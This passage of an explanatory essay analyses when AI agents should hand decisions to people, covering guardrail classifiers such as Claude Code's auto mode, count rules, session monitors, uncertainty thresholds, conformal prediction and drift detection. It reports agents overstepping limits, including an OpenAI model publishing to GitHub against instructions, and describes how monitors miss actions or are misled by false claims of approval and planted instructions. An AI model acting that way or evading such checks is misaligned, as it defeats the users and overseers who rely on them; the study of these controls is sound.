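| Alarm only if both checks flag | 8.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
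| Alarm if either check flags | 9.9 | 199 | 0.1 |

Requiring both checks to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the misses. Acting on either check does the reverse. The company can get some of both benefits by refusing an action if either check flags it and calling a person only if both do. People would then receive about nine alarms a day, nearly all of them real, but the agents would have to work around roughly 200 refusals of harmless actions.

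### When two checks make the same mistakes

These gains shrink if the checks share a cause of error. Suppose half of the first check's false alarms arise because neither check has information showing that a certain server belongs to the company. About 50 false alarms a day would then remain under the agreement rule, instead of one. If the checks also shared half their misses, the either-check rule would let through a dangerous action about every two days, instead of every ten.

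Auto mode's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages agree. The first stage is fast, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and can clear it. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

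| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At the company with 10,000 actions a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of them, and both stages together about 40. But both stages together would miss 1.7 dangerous actions a day, compared with 0.7 for the first stage alone. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A standard interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

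The two stages are far from independent, because they use the same prompt and evidence and differ only in the final instruction. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. It might, for example, take "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history. A third check of the same conversation by the same model could easily repeat that mistake.

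A guardrail model might not be able to tell an authorised operation from the same operation without authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests three models on 24 pairs of such operations. One model judged both versions correctly in only 4 pairs, while the others did so in 23 and 20.

New information can help more than another opinion. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Before a command that might destroy unsaved work, Claude Code now also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

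A human reviewer can miss the same dangerous commands as a classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but they refused 6. Some of these commands may have looked harmless to both.

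Anthropic sells the product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so a developer guarding a real database might do better. Still, the result suggests that having a person review every alarm helps less than one would expect from the separate error rates of the person and the alarm, even before approval fatigue sets in.

Auto mode did much worse in other testing. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81.0% of actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others in a stress test of 128 scenarios. This is a second-hand account, and the scenarios systematically varied features such as how much an action would affect, whereas Anthropic drew its 52 cases from real sessions. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without calling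 it. Among the kinds of action that should reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. An organisation with unusual permissions should measure the error rates on its own work before relying on either set of figures.

### Counting trips

Under a count rule, the system hands off to a person after a set number of blocked actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the thresholds are three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change them. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total. At either threshold, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

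If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, three in a row would be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. Twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. A single block therefore gives the user little information, but three in a row suggest a cause other than chance.

Repeated blocks may mean that the agent keeps pursuing an outcome the user would not want. More often, according to Anthropic, they are false alarms that occur because the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. A person can help in either case, by redirecting the agent or by having the blocked server added to the trusted list.

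Waiting for a third refusal is risky because the guardrail could miss a dangerous action in the meantime. Suppose an agent tries dangerous actions repeatedly, and the guardrail independently misses 17% of them. The chance that it blocks three in a row is 0.83³, or 57%, so there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the hand-off. In practice the guardrail would probably give similar verdicts on similar attempts, which makes the exact figure unreliable. But requiring several refusals before a hand-off is clearly wrong where one success would be disastrous.

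When an action could cause severe harm, the first tripped guardrail should either block the action or refer it to a person. For example, Anthropic's classifier is designed to always block data exfiltration, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside server, even if the user asks for it. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Designers also have to decide what changes after a hand-off. In Claude Code, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. That is convenient if the blocks were false alarms, but a user could restore the agent's autonomy with one click and never review them. Wu and colleagues instead propose a circuit breaker that lowers the system's autonomy level and sends the remaining work to people when vetoes cluster. They also treat a guardrail that never trips as suspicious, so someone has to investigate if the approval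 rate reaches 100% with no recent change in policy.

The hospital design is less proven than Claude Code. In a bench test, it intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults that Wu and colleagues inserted into proposals based on synthetic patient records, and 87.4% of 500 inserted into proposals based on an archive of hospital records. They derived the faults from the checker's own rules, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it would catch errors on a real ward. No transaction in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results can't show how often the checker would let good work through.

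### When no person is present

Count rules depend on somebody being available to answer, but developers often run Claude Code unattended, for instance overnight. When Anthropic launched auto mode, such a run ended as soon as it reached either threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working, unless the developer has set up a tool to receive the prompts.

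The change keeps false alarms from stopping long jobs, but it also removes the limit on how many times an unattended agent can attempt dangerous actions. Under the same simplified assumptions, the guardrail has only about a 2% chance of blocking twenty dangerous attempts in a row. A cautious team could have its own scheduler stop the run after a set number of refusals.

Claude Code is stricter when the check itself fails. If Anthropic's server reviews an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, and ten such responses in a row can stop the agent's turn. This is the right default, since otherwise a broken guardrail would let every action through.

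These settings now affect many more people than those who first chose auto mode, because Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

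### When each action looks acceptable

A count rule cannot help if no guardrail trips. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model published results on GitHub despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another case, it took steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

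It then built a monitor that reads the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. After a single trip, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may continue if the alarm was false.

That is practical if the monitor raises few alarms per session. If the 10,000 daily actions in the earlier example belonged to 100 sessions, and the monitor wrongly paused 1% of sessions, the company would get one false alarm a day instead of 100. But a pattern may become visible only after several steps have taken effect, so the monitor cannot replace the gates on irreversible actions. The person who decides whether to continue also wants the task finished, and may be too quick to call the alarm false.

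OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine if it had not timed out. The low-severity rating seems to depend partly on that lucky timeout. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays.

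Based on this evidence, OpenAI restored limited access under continued monitoring. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks and said it was still tuning the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Why the trigger must run outside the system

If an agent decides when to call a person, the same error that makes an action dangerous can also keep the agent from calling. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before deleting it. The check, the counter and the blocking mechanism therefore need to run in separate software that the agent cannot change.

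Text in a session can still mislead a classifier that runs separately from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier reads a session, because the agent might give a plausible but false reason for an action, such as that the user had already approved it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. The classifier sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions.

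Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the content it retrieved, it can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel a particular job looked the job up or invented the name. Anthropic tried including both, but that made the classifier worse at catching overstepping. Anthropic also tried giving it only the agent's actions, which produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

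Wu and colleagues further separate the checker from the agent by having people write and revise the checker's rules instead of letting it learn from the agent's output. A checker trained alongside the agent might gradually come to approve unsafe actions. Hand-written rules avoid this, but someone has to keep them up to date.

Separation becomes harder when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its task from the first where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before delegation, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and reviews the work at the end. If that review finds a problem, the first agent receives the work with a warning. No person has to see the warning, so an organisation that wants a hand-off at this point must add one.

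## How uncertain must a system be before it hands over?

Guardrails miss many mistakes because the action itself is allowed. An invoice agent might pay the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, for an ordinary amount and from the right account. The only warning may be the agent's own uncertainty about who sent the invoice. With an uncertainty threshold, the invoice goes to a person if the estimated chance of error exceeds a set figure. A designer can work out that figure from the costs of errors and reviews instead of picking a round number such as 10%.

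### Deriving the threshold from costs

In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if declining carries a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a fraction *c* of the penalty for an error, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule with *c* = 0.2 and two possible answers. The classifier answers only if one of them has a probability above 80%. It makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

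When a declined case goes to a person, the cost of declining has two parts, the person's time and the person's own mistakes. Let an error cost *C* and a review cost *h*, and let the system and the reviewer err with probabilities *p* and *q*. Acting alone costs *pC* on average, and handing over costs *h* + *qC*. The system should therefore hand over when

*p* > *h*/*C* + *q*

If an error costs €5,000, a review costs €20 and the reviewer errs 1% of the time, the system should hand over when its own chance of error exceeds 20/5,000 + 1%, or 1.4%. If an overloaded reviewer errs 5% of the time, this threshold rises to 5.4%, so the system should keep more cases. If waiting for the reviewer adds €30 in late fees, the first threshold becomes (20 + 30)/5,000 + 1%, or 2%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which these costs vary between cases.

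As errors become more expensive, *h*/*C* shrinks towards zero but *q* does not. This gives an odd result for the database deletion discussed earlier, where a mistake would cost €2 million and the agent was 99.9% confident. With a reviewer who errs 1% of the time, the threshold is 1.001%. The agent's uncertainty is 0.1%, so under the formula it would delete the database without handing over.

The formula is wrong here because it applies to a person who decides afresh, as a radiologist does with an unread scan. When a person checks a proposed deletion, a mistake gets through only if both the agent and the person are wrong. If the reviewer catches a share *k* of the agent's errors, and wrongly refusing a good deletion costs little, the agent should hand over when *p* > *h*/(*kC*). Even a reviewer as weak as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would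 save €272 on average for €20 of work.

A system that can make two kinds of error with very different costs needs two thresholds. Suppose that missing a fraudulent payment costs €5,000, blocking an honest one costs €100, and a human review costs €20 and is always correct. The system should approve payments with less than a 0.4% chance of fraud, block those above 80%, and send the rest to a person. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that organisations usually don't know these costs exactly.

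All these thresholds minimise average loss. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) warns that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings, where rare failures can cause most of the harm. If one mistake in a certain kind of action could bankrupt a company, the company should always require human approval for that kind of action, however low the system's uncertainty.

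### Estimating the chance of error

Chow assumed that the classifier has the true probabilities, which real systems lack. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are substantially wrong. Low thresholds are especially hard to check. To be 95% sure that a class of answers has an error rate below 1.4%, an organisation would need to check about 213 cases and find no errors.

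A useful uncertainty estimate must be calibrated and must rank risky cases above safe ones. A system that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a reviewer find the wrong answers. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For ranking, they use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking.

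A system can rank cases fairly well and still be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. After they excluded those that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50% chance. Its ratings still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher were about three times as likely to be resolved as the rest. Because there were only nine successes, the evidence for its ranking ability is much weaker than the evidence for its overconfidence.

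*Model scores* take the least computation of any uncertainty estimate. A classifier produces a score for each possible answer, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If answers with a score of 90% turn out to be right 70% of the time, the designer can relabel them as 70%. This recalibration requires cases whose answers have been checked, and it does not improve how the scores rank answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial providers often withhold the scores and that training on human feedback can distort them.

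*Agreement among repeated answers* needs no access to the model's internals. If a model gives the same answer in 19 of 20 attempts, the designer treats the model as fairly certain. Twenty attempts take twenty times as much computing as one, and a model that repeats the same mistake looks certain. The attempts should also vary the wording. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) put the same decisions to ten models in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by up to 52.5 percentage points.

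*Stated confidence* is easier still, since the designer only has to ask the model how sure it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. But five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Small models' stated confidence can be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, and that the spread of their word probabilities was a better guide.

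Agents are harder to calibrate than models that answer one question, because errors compound over many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted they would succeed 77% of the time. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. This fits the explanation in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple model to estimate confidence from features of the agent's entire run, and it beat standard methods on eight benchmarks.

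### Choosing a threshold from past cases

A designer who has enough checked cases can set a confidence threshold without trusting the system's stated probabilities. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only the cases where its confidence is above the threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage at different thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve.

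Suppose a company sorts 1,000 past cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, and finds 40 errors. The table shows five points on the curve and the total cost at each, assuming, as before, €5,000 per error and €20 per review.

| Coverage | Errors in the answers (risk) | Error rate in the group just added | Total cost if the reviewer errs 1% of the time | Total cost if the reviewer errs 5% of the time |
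|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | €70,000 | €270,000 |
| 50% | 2 (0.4%) | 0.4% | €45,000 | €145,000 |
| 80% | 8 (1.0%) | 2% | €54,000 | €94,000 |
| 95% | 20 (2.1%) | 8% | €103,500 | €113,500 |
| 100% | 40 (4.0%) | 40% | €200,000 | €200,000 |

With the better reviewer, the cheapest of these options is to let the system answer half the cases. The 300 cases added between 50% and 80% coverage have an error rate of 2%, above the 1.4% threshold, so each costs €100 on average if the system answers and €70 if the reviewer does. The risk column shows 1.0% at 80% coverage because it averages these cases with 500 very safe ones, so comparing that figure with the threshold makes 80% coverage look safe when it isn't. With the overloaded reviewer, the threshold is 5.4%, and the system should answer the 300 added cases as well.

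The curve depends on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. If the scores carried no information, every group would have a 4% error rate, and the company would do best to review everything or nothing.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

*Conformal prediction* turns unreliable scores into a statistical guarantee by having the system produce a set of possible answers. The system can act if the set contains a single answer, and asks a human if it contains several.

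Suppose a designer has 400 past cases with known right answers and wants the set of answers for a new case to include the right one at least 85% of the time. For each past case, the designer subtracts the model's score for the right answer from 1, so a high result means the model did badly. The designer then sorts the results and takes the 341st smallest, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341. If that value is 0.7, the set for a new case contains every answer with a score of at least 0.3.

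The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but it applies only to the average over all new cases. The rate can fall below 85% for particular kinds of case, including those in which the system acts alone. Suppose the system acts alone when the set contains a single answer, which happens in 60 of 100 cases, and the right answer is missing from the set in 15. If all 15 are among those 60, a quarter of the system's independent actions are wrong. A company that wants to apply the cost threshold should therefore measure the error rate in the single-answer cases separately.

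The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If a robot's designers calibrate it in a tidy kitchen and a customer uses it in a cluttered one, the 85% guarantee no longer holds. Gradual change can also break it.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the method. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model listed up to four possible next steps, and the system added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model scored the options, and conformal prediction selected which to keep. If there were two bowls on the counter and the options for both were kept, the robot asked which one to use. For single-step tasks, labelling 400 calibration examples took about an hour and a half.

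In one experiment, a robot arm used conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help as it sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been told. Over 50 trials, it completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. A simpler method, which used the model's probabilities without calibrating them, completed 72% when tuned to choose correct plans equally often, but it asked for help at 72% of steps instead of 58%. The robot using conformal prediction still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, so it rarely completed a whole task autonomously.

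In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. This is because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not whether the arm can carry it out. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards particular answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. They also assumed that the person always answers correctly, which amounts to setting *q* to zero.

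The repeated-answer method, which used 20 differently worded prompts, had the same weakness as other agreement measures. In some scenarios the model did not choose the right option in any of the 20 attempts, so that option was missing from the resulting set and asking for a choice within the set could not recover it.

### Learning when the reviewer does better

Using a single value of *q* assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. The cases that confuse a system may also confuse the reviewer, so *q* should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system would hand over. *Learning to defer* trains the hand-off rule on the reviewer's past decisions as well as the right answers. Madras and colleagues proposed it in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

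A rule based only on the system's uncertainty can prioritise the wrong scan for hand-over. With *h*/*C* at 0.4% as before, consider a blurred scan on which the system has a 5% chance of error and radiologists err on 8% of similar images. The threshold is 8.4%, so the system should keep the scan. On a second scan, the system has only a 2% chance of error, but radiologists err on 0.5% of similar images. The threshold is 0.9%, so this scan should go to a radiologist.

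A system's uncertainty is useful for deciding when it should hand over. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added uncertainty to a learning-to-defer method for diagnosing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The new version deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96.

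*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that works with a diagnostic AI nobody can modify. CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis in each past case. It then estimates the range of scores in which the clinician does better than the AI, and defers cases in that range to the clinician. Because confirmed cancers are rare (243 in the 12,169 cases used to fit the rule), CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few unusual patients do not determine the range.

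CoDoC was tested on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. The centres' normal procedure, which used two readers and a third opinion where needed, detected 67.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. CoDoC, deferring some cases to that procedure, detected 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On those figures, false alarms fell by about a fifth, although the paper's summary gives 25%.

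The results for tuberculosis were less favourable. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial chest X-ray systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence scores could have made a significant improvement. A hospital should therefore test whether a product's scores contain enough information before basing a hand-off on them.

These results all came from old records of scans that clinicians had read in their ordinary work, so the study could not test how clinicians behave when they receive only the cases an AI has passed on. Google DeepMind (2023) itself described the medical settings as hypothetical. Prospective evidence came later from a breast-screening study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, after an AI had excluded the low-risk ones. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds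 more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women recalled for further tests also rose.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

Tests suggest that agents are bad at judging when to ask a human, which is a problem if a designer leaves the threshold to them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but not the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not.

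The models were no more likely to stop when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report. In some runs, an agent cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Newer models may be better at stopping, but getting better at completing tasks doesn't guarantee that. Across successive GPT-5 models, accuracy rose on tasks the models should complete and fell on tasks they should leave alone.

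*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed, and gives them a tool for asking about those facts. With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing facts, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

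Those falls make it look as if the agents asked less often than they did, because missing a single fact meant failing the task. Claude's questions covered 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks. If it found each fact independently at that rate, it would find all the facts in a task missing four only about 14% of the time. The more useful result for a designer is that Claude asked about 11% of the missing facts when Trinh and colleagues took away its access to the database and left it with only the task description. Most gaps become visible only during the work, so a single uncertainty check at the start would miss them.

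Asking a model what it would do is also a poor test of what it does. Pochampally gave ten models descriptions of proposed actions and then had them carry out similar tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models were also tested on written rules that determined whether to ask, and they followed them with balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100%. These results favour telling an agent exactly when to stop over relying on its own judgement, though software outside the agent still has to enforce the rule.

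A separate controller can also decide whether to hand over. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one to choose between asking the user, looking something up, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. It scores each option by its predicted chance of success, minus penalties for interaction cost and for the risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. This extends the cost threshold by adding lookup as a less burdensome alternative to asking a person. For example, an agent unsure of a supplier's name can often check the register.

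The controller was trained by copying the state of a simulated task at 1,036 decision points and trying every available option from each, because ordinary logs don't show what the untried options would have done. The controller raised a small model's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575. This gain depended on limiting how often the controller intervened, and only small models were tested, so the evidence for the approach is still early.

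### What about confident errors?

The main objection to any uncertainty threshold is that the system's worst mistakes may be ones it makes with high confidence, so they never trigger a hand-off. For example, an agent that has high confidence in the wrong supplier will pay it without requesting review. Lowering the threshold helps little if such errors are scattered among many correct answers. In the earlier table, the 500 most confident cases contain two errors, which cost €10,000. Sending all 500 to the better reviewer would cost €35,000 in time and the reviewer's own mistakes.

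Defenders of thresholds can reply that other hand-offs catch some confident errors. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have withheld, and only a lack of funds in the simulated account stopped them. A fixed gate on large transfers would have stopped all three, but it would not stop payment for an ordinary invoice from going to the wrong supplier.

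Random audits, in which a person checks a sample of cases regardless of the system's confidence, can catch those ordinary errors. They prevent few of them, because an audit of 5% of confident cases catches at most one confident error in twenty, but they are much better at revealing that the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the company in the table believes its confident cases have an error rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is 3%. A random sample of 100 would contain two or more errors about 80% of the time, compared with about 6% of the time if the rate really were 0.4%. The audit costs €2,000 in reviews, and a bad result would justify sending the whole group to a person, since 3% is above the 1.4% threshold.

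That is a calculation, not evidence from a deployment, and it assumes the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who sees only what the agent saw may make the same mistake, so the audit needs outside information, such as a phone call to the supplier or the bank details on the original contract. Gathering it takes longer than an ordinary review, so auditors can do it for 100 cases but not for every payment.

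## When should drift lower a system's autonomy?

Drift appears only across many cases. An audit can show that an invoice agent's error rate has doubled, but not which of tomorrow's invoices it will get wrong. The other triggers (fixed gates, guardrails and uncertainty thresholds) each pick out a single case, which the system can hand to a person. The fitting response to drift is usually a demotion, in which the company moves a whole class of actions, such as paying foreign invoices, to a tier where a person decides each one. The class stays there until the company has evidence that the agent is reliable again.

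ClinGuard, the design by Wu and colleagues for AI agents that handle hospital paperwork, can lower an agent's autonomy automatically in response to either events or drift. It checks events, such as a failed delivery or a cluster of vetoes, as they arrive, and can stop an action already under way. It evaluates drift over a rolling window, seven days by default, so a drift signal comes too late to stop the action in progress.

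### Kinds of drift

Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices a day and gets 2% of them wrong. An error costs €1,000, a review costs €20 and the reviewer errs 1% of the time. By the cost formula for uncertainty thresholds, the agent should hand over when its chance of error exceeds 20/1,000 + 1%, or 3%. It can therefore work alone at its current error rate, but should no longer do so if that rate drifts up to 4%.

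*Drift in the inputs* can cause that rise even if the agent's error rate on each type of invoice stays the same. Suppose the agent errs on 1.5% of domestic invoices and 11.5% of foreign ones. If 5% of invoices are foreign, the overall error rate is 2%. If the company expands abroad and the foreign share reaches 25%, the overall rate is 4%. Demoting the agent on all invoices would waste reviewers' time on domestic ones, which are still well below the 3% threshold. The foreign invoices were above the threshold from the start, but the overall rate was below it while they were a small share of the total.

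*Drift in outcome rates* means some outcomes become more common while each type of case looks the same as before. If the share of fraudulent invoices rises from 0.1% to 1%, a check that catches 90% of fraud will miss ten in every 10,000 invoices instead of one. The agent's probabilities also become outdated, so an invoice it gives a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent now has about a 4% chance.

*Drift in the relation between inputs and right answers*, often called concept drift, is the hardest to see. For example, if a tax authority changes how companies must treat a certain service, the invoices will look the same, but the agent's old treatment of them will be wrong.

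In April 2020, drift led a University of Michigan hospital to switch off a sepsis alarm made by the software company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and fever is one of its signs. According to Finlayson and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the same model's daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The increase didn't show how many alerts were wrong, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but it was a good reason to check.

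### Why a model update reopens the tier

Updating the system has much the same effect as a change in the world, because the old error rate was measured on a version that no longer runs. Better average performance isn't enough to justify keeping the same level of autonomy, since a new model can get worse at leaving alone the tasks it should not do, as the later GPT-5 models did.

Wu and colleagues grant autonomy for a particular combination of task type, procedure version and hospital unit. When the model or the rules change, the hospital has to establish a new baseline. Whenever a rule changes, it replays stored cases and compares the results under the old and new versions. Someone must review every case that the new version blocks but the old one allowed, and a named person must approve every case that the new version allows but the old one blocked.

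*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for authorising robots, limits autonomy according to how a robot learns. Its autonomy levels run from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits). A robot whose model is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2, unless each site controls its updates. These caps are sensible, but they cover only changes in the robot. A robot with a frozen model can still become unsuited to its work if a care home starts admitting residents with different needs.

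### Detecting drift from correct answers

If auditors determine the right answer for a random sample of cases, a company can track the error rate directly. The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots each day's result against a fixed limit. With 50 audited invoices a day and an error rate of 2%, the average is one error a day. If the company sets the alarm at five errors, it will get a false alarm about once in 310 days. A jump to a 20% error rate would nearly always trigger the alarm the same day. A rise to 4% would take about 20 days on average to trigger it, because the chart compares each day's result with the limit separately.

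A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate and a rate that would justify demotion, here 2% and 4%. An error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, to the sum. A correct case is slightly less likely at 4%, so it adds ln(0.96/0.98), which is −0.0206. After each audited case, the new sum is

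*S* = max(0, previous *S* + 0.693 for an error, or − 0.0206 for a correct case)

and the alarm goes off when *S* reaches a chosen level, such as 4.

While the error rate stays at 2%, the sum tends to fall by 0.0063 per case, so it keeps returning to zero. At 4% it rises by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.0079 per case. It therefore takes roughly 4/0.0079, or 500 audited cases, to reach the alarm. At 50 audits a day, that is ten days. (The true average is a little shorter, because the sum can't fall below zero.)

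A lower alarm level gives faster detection and many more false alarms:

| Alarm level | Audited cases to detect a rise to 4% | Audited cases between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 (5 days) | about 1,000 (20 days) |
| 3 | 380 (8 days) | about 3,400 (68 days) |
| 4 | 500 (10 days) | about 10,000 (200 days) |

In the example, an alarm level of 4 is much cheaper than a level of 2 unless drift is very frequent. At an error rate of 4%, an invoice costs €40 on average if the agent handles it alone and €30 if a person does. With 1,000 invoices a day, each day of delay in demoting the agent wastes €10,000, and level 2 saves about €50,000 over level 4 whenever real drift occurs. But a needless demotion also wastes €10,000 a day, because the agent's invoices cost only €20 each when its error rate is 2%. If the company takes a week to establish that an alarm was false, each false alarm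 costs €70,000, and level 2 produces one every few weeks.

A company can take smaller steps before fully demoting a system. In the graded response that Dai and colleagues propose, a system that breaches a threshold first loses some of its permitted actions. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy, and if the high risk continues, it needs human authorisation before it commits to anything. The invoice company could similarly double its audits when the sum reaches 2 and demote the agent only at 4. The sum would then take about two and a half days to rise from 2 to 4, instead of five, and a false warning would cost €1,000 a day in extra audits.

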